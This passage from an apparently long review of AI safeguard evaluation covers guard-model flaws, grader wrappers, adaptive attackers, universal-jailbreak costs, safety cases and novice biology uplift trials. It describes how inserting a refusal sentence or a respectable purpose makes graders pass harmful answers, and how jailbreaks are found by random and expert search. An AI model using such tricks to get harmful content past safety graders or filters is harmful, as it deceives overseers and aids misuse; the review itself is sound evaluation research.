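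Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, studied this problem in guard models, which are classifiers that label requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Developers use them as both filters and graders. The researchers first examined two training datasets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model trained on such data can do well by treating refusal wording as proof that an answer is harmless.

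To test whether guard models do this, Feng and colleagues inserted a short refusal sentence into harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tested nine guard models with three refusal sentences and three other sentences as a control. The table gives the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
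|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 added 5,200 harmless answers of more varied kinds, such as ones that explain a danger or suggest an alternative. The results are consistent with the training data causing the error, but they don't prove it, because they cover only five models, which also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed what their training data contain, made the same error. Smaller versions of a guard model were usually worse than larger ones.

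These differences are far larger than three points. WildGuard detected 67% of the harmful answers before the insertion. One of the refusal sentences accounted for all of its changed verdicts, so its sensitivity with that sentence would be only about 30%, unless the sentence also corrected some earlier misses. Suppose a hypothetical safeguard only adds this sentence to every answer, and half the answers are harmful with or without it. Measured by WildGuard, attack success would fall by about 19 points (0.377 × 50), although the true effect is zero.

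Feng and colleagues reduced this error without retraining by suppressing a small set of components inside each guard model that contributed to it. Across seven guard models, this cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and largely preserved normal performance.

### Wrappers that flip verdicts

A grader's verdicts also vary at random, so a changed verdict is not always caused by style. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured both random variation and the effect of style, using 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. The researchers added fixed pieces of text, called wrappers, before or after the saved answers without changing the answers themselves. Six wrappers made harmful answers sound safer, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. Eight graders judged each answer with and without the wrappers, and the researchers calculated the flip rate,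 the share of correct verdicts that changed. For most graders, they also submitted the unchanged answers three times to measure how often each grader's verdict varied.

The table covers two of the wrappers for harmful answers. One opened with a refusal and the other gave the material a respectable purpose.

| Grader | Flip rate, added refusal | Flip rate, added purpose | Disagreement with itself |
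|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, instructions to ignore tone | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most graders hardly reacted to the wrappers, and DeepSeek's grades flipped no more often than they ordinarily do. GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4 had large errors, but on different wrappers. Both GPT-4o mini rows use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the grading instructions. The general instructions already included a warning that an answer may begin with a refusal and still be harmful, but shorter instructions to grade only the content worked much better.

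Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict helped little. GPT-4o mini's flip rate for the added refusal fell from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the wrong verdict all three times on 11.9% of the answers with an added purpose.

An added refusal arguably changes what an answer says as well as how it sounds, so Zhou and colleagues reported separately on wrappers that added only commentary, such as a disclaimer. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The effect of style alone is much smaller, but still several times these graders' disagreement with themselves.

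The direction of the error is hard to predict. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to recognise 10 harmful answers it had missed, and a moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to recognise 16. The size of the error also depends on which model wrote the answer. The added refusal flipped GPT-4o mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful answers from Vicuna, an older open model, but on only 8% of those from GPT-4. A safeguard could therefore seem to work better on one model than another because of the grader.

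Two people checked 100 of the flips and confirmed 90 as grader errors. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled an answer as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One of the checkers was among the paper's authors, and the other checked only some of the answers. The graders were small or mid-sized models, so the strongest current models may do better. The main limitation is that the researchers in both studies wrote or selected the added text themselves, so their error rates indicate what a change of style can do to a grader but not how often a real safeguard causes such a change.

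### Different definitions of success

Graders can also disagree because they count different things. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times without any attack. They counted a request as successful if at least one of its 100 answers passed the grader.

| What counted as success | Successful requests |
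|---|---|
| The answer contains no refusal phrase from a list | 100% |
| A trained classifier rates the answer as risky | 80% |
| A language model rates the answer as specific and convincing | 50% |
| One author's informal review | About 42% |

The score of 100% means only that each request received at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. The usefulness grader in the third row comes closer to measuring what matters for misuse, but nobody had measured its accuracy on these answers. The procedures also differed in how they chose among the 100 answers, so the gap between 100% and 50% is not due only to graders scoring the same text differently.

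Counting the best of many answers also multiplies false alarms. If a grader wrongly marks a share f of harmless answers as harmful, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K answers is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

Suppose a test samples several answers per attack and counts the attack as successful if the grader marks any of them harmful. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have an expected attack success rate of 39.5% with 50 answers per attack and 63% with 100. If its developer then adds a filter that replaces every answer with a fixed refusal, which the grader always classifies correctly, the 63% falls to zero, though there was no harm to prevent. A low error rate on single answers may therefore not be enough, so a developer has to check a grader on the whole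 procedure that produces the published number.

Researchers often don't define success themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the grading model and 23 gave none. A reader of such a paper may not know whether "success" means that the model gave a useful answer or only that it didn't apologize.

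Wan and colleagues had eight graders judge the same answers from two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One author labelled the 1,040 answers from one automated attack and counted 48 as harmful. The published numbers of misses and false alarms are enough to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of four graders. They are also enough to calculate the constant by which each of these graders would multiply a true effect if the grader were equally accurate in both arms.

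| Grader | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Se + Sp − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98% | 0.92 |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97% | 0.83 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99% | 0.56 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95% | 0.23 |

OpenAI Moderation would report less than a quarter of the true effect. The list of refusal phrases did quite well here, but the same kind of list gave a misleading score of 100% in the test with repeated requests. A grader's accuracy on one set of answers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

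Some of these misses and false alarms occur because graders define a harmful answer differently. Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The attack success rate also depends on the score an answer needs to count as a success. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a threshold of 3 and 1.3% with a threshold of 5.

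Changing the grader did not reverse large effects. By all eight graders' scores, disabling a model's refusals produced far more harmful answers than the automated attack did. For Llama 3, however, the difference ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the grader.

### Did the ranking of models stay the same?

This happened in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran eight attacks on three open models and graded the answers by the first three methods in their test with repeated requests. These are the average attack success rates, calculated from the published results.

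| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Usefulness grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

All three graders rank the models in the same order, but the difference between the first and last model is 42 points by refusal phrases and 13 by the classifier. A developer's estimate of a safeguard's effect could therefore vary greatly with the choice of grader. The ranking of attacks was much less consistent across graders. One family of attacks came first by refusal phrases, with 96.0%, and last by the usefulness grader, with 2.7%. In 31 of 50 answers, Vicuna only restated the request.

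Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Zhou and colleagues found that graders disagreed about which of four models was safest, even without wrappers. Most graders marked between 93% and 100% of each model's supposedly harmful answers as unsafe, and for most graders the safest model often changed when the researchers resampled the data. Some wrappers also changed the ranking, but the differences between models were so small that this could have been chance.

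Wan and colleagues found that two automated graders gave opposite results on which model was easier to attack. By the human labels, the automated attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but 16 of 26 from Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Each grader's accuracy differed between the two models, just as accuracy can differ between two arms. Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of the eight graders gave rates for the two models that were within one percentage point of each other.

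### Changing the format of the question

A question's format can affect scores as much as the grader does. Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores were higher on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points for avoiding social bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for resisting sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). The ranking on sycophancy also changed, with GPT-5.2 leading Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form but trailing it by 60% to 75% in open-ended form. A program read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and grading.

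A change to the system around a model can change the format of the test questions without anyone noticing. Gringras also tested scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete a task. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate calls and combined the results. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. But the splitting usually removed the answer options, so the questions were no longer multiple-choice. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth regained nothing. For those four models, someone who only compared scores with and without the scaffold would have attributed the whole drop to less safe behaviour, although part of it came from the altered test.

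A grader that looked for refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. The tests covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and needless refusals, not misuse, and nobody knows whether format affects results on tests of harmful assistance to a similar degree.

### Human labels from both arms

The remedy for unequal accuracy is to have people label a random sample of answers from each arm, without relying on the grader's verdict. The developer can then estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm and correct each reported rate:

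p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In Schultzberg's case, the corrected rate is (58.55 − 5) / 0.85 = 63% for the old version and (58.30 − 5) / 0.82 = 65% for the new one, which restores the two-point gain. This correction needs labels from both versions. With labels from the old version alone, the developer would use 0.85 for both, get 63.0% and 62.7%, and still see a loss.

Measuring a small difference in the grader's accuracy between arms takes many labels. To measure a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of 1.5 points, people would have to label about 900 truly harmful answers in each arm. If only 3% of the answers in the protected arm are harmful, they would have to read about 30,000 answers from that arm to find 900.

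A strong safeguard makes the grader's sensitivity less important, because few harmful answers remain for it to miss. With 3% of answers harmful, even a 20-point loss of sensitivity lowers the reported rate by only 0.6 points. A three-point loss of specificity raises it by 2.9 points, almost as much as the true rate. Specificity is easier to measure here, since almost every answer in the sample is harmless. If it is still too small for a precise correction, Schultzberg suggests using the sample to set an upper limit on the difference in accuracy, which gives a range for the true effect.

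Human labels also contain errors. The annotator for Wan and colleagues could judge whether computer code would work but not whether claims about an unfamiliar country were false. Labelers need expert knowledge and a written definition of harm when the subject is dangerous and technical. They should also not know which study arm an answer came from, which is hard to arrange when the safeguard leaves visible traces such as a standard apology. Gringras removed traces of the scaffolds before grading, and a developer could do the same with a safeguard's standard phrases, as long as this doesn't remove part of what the answer tells the user.

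## Tests against attackers who adapt

Even with a perfect grader, an attack success rate does not measure what a determined person can get from a service. Most tests send prompts that researchers wrote in advance and report the average result. A real attacker sees each refusal, can change approach and try again, and may need only one success.

Let s(x) be the chance that prompt x gets a harmful answer. A test with m fixed prompts estimates the average

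(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₘ)) / m.

Someone who makes n attempts gets at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ),

where qₜ is the chance of success on attempt t if all the earlier ones failed. The attacker chooses each attempt after seeing how the service responded to the last, so a list of prompts that someone wrote earlier contains little information about these chances.

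Statistical guarantees for filters have the same limit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose the instructions for a language model that works as a filter, so that the share of attacks it misses stays below a level the developer sets. The method's certificate is valid for a finite sample, but it does not cover attackers who adapt or a change in the kinds of requests that arrive.

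### How persistence shrinks a 90% reduction

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 0.5%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Success without the safeguard | Success with the safeguard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
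| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 500 | about 100% | 92% | 8% |

All four rows describe the same safeguard. A developer who reports a 90% reduction is right about people who try once, but greatly overstates the effect on people who try 500 times.

The second row also applies to a service that bans accounts after 20 attempts, if banned users cannot return. For someone willing to make 500 attempts, the ban alone lowers the chance of success from about 100% to 64%, and the safeguard alone lowers it to 92%. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted 59% for the pair, but the true figure is 9.5%. The pair does much better than predicted because the ban limits the number of attempts and the safeguard makes each attempt less likely to succeed. The filters in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, by contrast, did worse together than their separate results suggested.

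This advantage disappears if people can easily open new accounts. An attacker with five accounts gets 100 attempts and a 39% chance of success, and one with 25 accounts gets 500 attempts and a 92% chance. The safeguard's value therefore depends partly on identity checks, which a test of prompts does not cover.

The average number of attempts needed for a success is 1/p, so the safeguard raises it from 20 to 200 however persistent the attacker is. How much harm this tenfold increase in effort prevents depends on how much effort people are willing to make.

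### When attempts are not independent

The table assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts violate this assumption, so the true figures may be lower or higher.

A safeguard may work much better on some tasks than on others. Suppose it fails 5% of the time on one task in ten and never fails on the rest. The average success rate for attackers is 0.5% on the first attempt and 10% after 500 attempts, because repetition helps only on the tasks where the safeguard sometimes fails. If it instead failed 0.5% of the time on every task, the first-attempt average would be the same, but the success rate after 500 attempts would be 92%. An average over a fixed prompt set cannot distinguish these two safeguards.

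Extrapolating from repeated tries depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent requests to Llama 2 repeatedly, and by one author's informal review, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. If every request had the same chance per try, that chance would be about 0.54%, and 99.6% of requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. If instead 42% of the requests were easy and the rest impossible, the figure would stay at 42% regardless of how many more tries were made. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that every possible request has a nonzero chance of getting a harmful answer.

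Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.5% and rises by half a percentage point with each attempt. By the twentieth attempt, when the ban takes effect, they have a 66% chance of having succeeded, compared with 9.5% if the attacker learns nothing.

Attackers can also improve their tools before they start. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examines what an attacker can achieve with limited computing power. It separates the computing used to improve an AI agent beforehand from the computing used during the attack, and rules out outside help so that any gain comes from the agent itself. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that about $36 of computing could raise an agent's success rate on one set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. The experiment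 measured capability and had no safeguard to get past, but it is relevant because the same agent scored very differently before and after a cheap improvement. The summary adds that hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

Attempts by different people are not independent either. Once someone publishes a reliable way past a safeguard, everyone's chance of success rises, and it falls again if the developer fixes the weakness. A success rate therefore describes a particular attacker at a particular time. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) lists the attacker's knowledge, capabilities, strategy and interaction budget among the factors that determine this rate, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that it is sensitive to how testers configure the attack.

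### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and three other organisations, propose measuring effort instead of a success rate. Their paper is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. It concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks.

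In the first step of the argument, experts on the threat write a set of requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. Its members may send any input, take the requests in any order and use any resource available to a novice. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer plots the number of requests each member fulfils against the time spent and combines the curves into one trend.

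If bans kept closing red-team members' accounts, the members would have less time to look for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells members when they would have lost one, and adds time to their record. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal strategies that the team can't use. AISI's own summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. Adding time this way assumes that bans don't slow the search for weaknesses in other ways, for example by making people more cautious about what they try.

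The result is the delay E(r) in the opening section's formula. To estimate risk, the developer combines it with the formula's other two curves, p(t) and f(t), which Clymer and colleagues call the time-cost curve and the willingness to pay.

To illustrate how the curves fit together, suppose a hundred people start an attempt each year and the safeguards delay any useful help from the assistant by 60 days.

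| Time people will spend | People | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 300 days | 10 | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Expected successes per year | | 2.1 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

The last column follows from the delay. Someone who spends 90 days on the protected service gets as far as someone who spends 30 days on the unprotected one, so the chance of success is 2%. Someone who spends 300 days on the protected service gets as far as someone who spends 240 days on the unprotected one, for which the example assumes a 25% chance.

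The safeguards prevent 4.1 successes a year (7.2 minus 3.1), but the protected assistant still adds 1.0 a year compared with having no assistant (3.1 minus 2.1). Most of the reduction is among people who would give up within 90 days, whose successes fall from 4.2 to 0.6. Successes among the ten most persistent people fall only from 3.0 to 2.5.

The paper's version of this calculation appears to contain a misprint. Its formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. Taken literally, this would mean that an assistant with no safeguards adds no risk.

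### How much the estimate depends on judgement

The red team measures only the delay, and the other inputs rest on expert judgement. Suppose that, in the example, the number of people who would spend 300 days were 20 instead of 10, and the number who would stop after 30 days were 50 instead of 60. The protected assistant would then add 2.0 successes a year, twice as many as before, even though the red team's results are the same. A developer with a limit of 1.5 would release the assistant under the first estimate and hold it back under the second. The number of very determined people is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

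Clymer and colleagues advise caution about any conclusion that is sensitive to the model's details, because its parameters are so uncertain. They also state that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that attempts are independent, but people may be more likely to try once they hear that an assistant can help.

Clymer and colleagues' remedy is to choose values that overstate the risk. They want red-team members who are more skilled than novices, earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards, and own no shares in the company. Safeguards that delay such people should delay novices at least as much, though they may not delay an expert group with more money. Clymer and colleagues recognise that too much caution can raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. It also makes the results less useful for comparing safeguards, because a developer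 that underestimates one safeguard's delay by a little and another's by a lot may rank the two in the wrong order.

The safety case also covers what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, an easy technique that gets past the safeguards for any request. With invented example values, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer who responded within one month would therefore have acted in time, but the three months are not a forecast. Clymer and colleagues warn that the argument works poorly for harms that people can cause quickly or with only a few requests, because the damage could happen before the developer responds.

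### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

Effort can also be measured in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four companies' leading models, and another 500 expert-guided combinations.

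| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | lower limit only |

Timm and colleagues report that costs vary more than a hundredfold. The two measured averages differ by a factor of only about five, so the rest of the range presumably comes from the lower limits. A large ratio also doesn't mean the higher cost would deter anyone. A hundred times $58 is $5,800, which the novice in the safety case could afford, so whether it prevents misuse again depends on what people are willing to pay.

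The results also differ between domains. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains the newer model had a similar number or more, and random search found more overall. The total therefore hides a large improvement in one of the most dangerous domains. The $58 figure is the cost of finding a weakness in any domain, so finding one in biology could cost much more. The comparison does not isolate a safeguard's effect, because the model itself changed.

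The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Compared with random search, expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was the weaker model under both, by a factor of 3.5 under random search and 1.7 under expert guidance. Across the ten model-domain pairs, the average success rates under the two kinds of search had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search was thus good at locating the weak points but greatly understated how vulnerable they were to an experienced attacker. Timm and colleagues also report that other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the order of the models.

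Of the things the cost figures leave out, adaptation by attackers matters most for misuse. Timm and colleagues describe attacks that change in response to the model under test as powerful, but excluded them because they are often more complex and expensive. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to a varied set of 1,500 fixed attacks. An attacker who adapts might get through a model that resisted all of them, or get through a less resistant model at a lower cost than the fixed attacks required.

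The 75% threshold can also make the estimated cost jump suddenly. For example, if a safeguard lowers a technique's success rate from 80% to 70%, the technique no longer counts as universal and the estimated cost rises, but a user can still get answers to most requests. The cost of finding a jailbreak also excludes the rest of the harmful project, such as equipment, materials and the skill to apply the answers.

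Making one service hard to misuse protects the public less if another is easy to misuse. Timm and colleagues warn that people could try different models until they find one that will help them. Talos, Cisco's security research group, watched one person abandon a model with restrictions and finish the task on an uncensored version.

### Why one success proves more than many failures

A single harmful answer proves that a service can still give harmful help, provided someone has verified that the answer is correct and useful, not a grader's false alarm. *The Illusion of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that provides actionable help with building a chemical weapon. One such case may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

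A safeguard can still have an effect even if attackers get past it. In the example with 500 attempts, 92% of attackers get past the safeguard, but on average they need ten times as many attempts as they would without it. To choose between two versions of a service, a developer needs comparable measurements of both.

Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence than finding one. If N independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/N (the 95% upper confidence bound, from solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05). After 1,000 failures, p could be 0.3%, and an attacker who made 500 attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance, the developer would need about 29,200 failures in a row. These figures apply only if attackers try the same things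 as testers.

The leaderboard's two clean results have this limitation. The known techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 of them at random. If those were a representative sample, finding no universal jailbreaks among them would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-guided attempts make a number that high less plausible, because they succeeded much more often than random ones on the two weaker models but never on these two. Still, the results cannot establish an upper limit on the cost or show that an attack is impossible. The lower limit on the cost depends partly on the amount of testing, so twice as many failed attempts would roughly double it even if the model stayed the same.

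However many attacks fail, they don't test the approaches that nobody tried. *The Illusion of Evaluation* therefore recommends treating red-team results as evidence about the search the testers carried out. Similarly, failing FAR.AI's minimal standard for safeguards proves a weakness, but meeting it does not guarantee security.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a guardrail must make infinitely many errors. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate and does not determine how likely a successful attack is or how much harm it would cause. A guardrail could make infinitely many errors yet fail so rarely that few attackers would benefit, so evaluators still have to measure how often it fails in practice.

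To argue that little harmful help remains, a developer needs evidence about the whole service. In the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, the test requests must represent what attackers would ask, the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in use, and the model must behave the same way in the test as in deployment. The red team must be at least as capable and motivated as the attackers, and there must be no other route by which the assistant could add substantial risk. One successful attack can refute the conclusion, but all of these claims must hold to support it. They must also continue to hold after release, when many more people look for weaknesses, so Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the service is available.

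## Trials with human participants

A red team can measure how hard it is to get harmful answers from a service, but not what an ordinary person would achieve with those answers. To learn that, researchers have to give people a task, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many in each group succeed. If the groups are assigned at random, they will on average be equally skilled and determined, so any difference in success beyond random variation is due to the AI. Two studies from 2026 compared beginners in biology with and without AI and reached very different results.

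### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone in a laboratory on five tasks that model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks involved no dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions.

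Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI in the trial. The models' safety classifiers were off. The models presumably still had refusal training, which Hong and colleagues do not discuss.

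The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their test was also one-sided, so it could have detected a benefit but not a harm.

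Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted rates of 12% and 27%. They overestimated both the novices and the AI, which is a reason to be cautious about safety cases that rely on expert estimates of how often attempts succeed.

Other results leaned in favour of the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 or so, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

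The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded within four of the tasks. Progress through these steps is a proxy for completion, and it suggested a benefit that completion of the core sequence didn't show. Only nine people completed that sequence, so nobody can tell whether the proxy exaggerated the benefit or the trial was too small to detect it.

### A computer-based study with 57 novices

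In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who tested filters) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use many models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with safeguards in place. The others had only the internet.

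The study randomly assigned only some of its participants. The 47 who had scientific training and could program typically did one long task, and the researchers assigned them at random to work with or without AI. The other ten answered many shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. This alternation controls for differences between people, but it lets participants foresee which condition comes next.

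Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

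The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper they needed. They suggest this removed the need to search for the right literature, where AI might have helped most. The instructions also left out a required section by mistake, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Why the results differ

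| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Tasks | Physical laboratory work | Questions and coding on a computer |
| Assignment | Random | Partly random |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same generation |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | In place |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | About 17% with AI, 5% without |

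Low statistical power explains part of the gap. From a starting accuracy of 5%, the computer study's interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold increase in accuracy. The laboratory trial's interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62. The two ranges barely overlap, so it is possible but unlikely that both studies had the same true effect.

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, because participants in both used several of the same ones. The laboratory group also had access to GPT-5 in the final weeks and faced no safety classifiers, which should have made its AI more helpful.

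Experience with AI may matter more. Some participants in the computer study had worked as testers of language models or had written prompts for them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many of their problems were visual. Heavier use didn't predict success in the cell culture task, but this is weak evidence against the value of skill, since people who struggle may also ask more questions.

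The tasks themselves are probably the main reason. In the computer study, 80.5% of participants with AI asked a model directly for an answer, which they could then submit. In the laboratory study, participants had to carry out the steps by hand, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and novices had trouble spotting the errors. To separate the effect of the task from the other differences, researchers would have to give a written and a physical version of the same problem to people with the same training and models.

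A smaller laboratory study was inconclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience into two groups. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed the work, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the AI had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference.

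### What the trials imply for test scores

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same test on which novices in the other study improved so much. A high score on this test is therefore good evidence that a model can help novices answer such questions, but does not reliably show how much it helps them with laboratory work.

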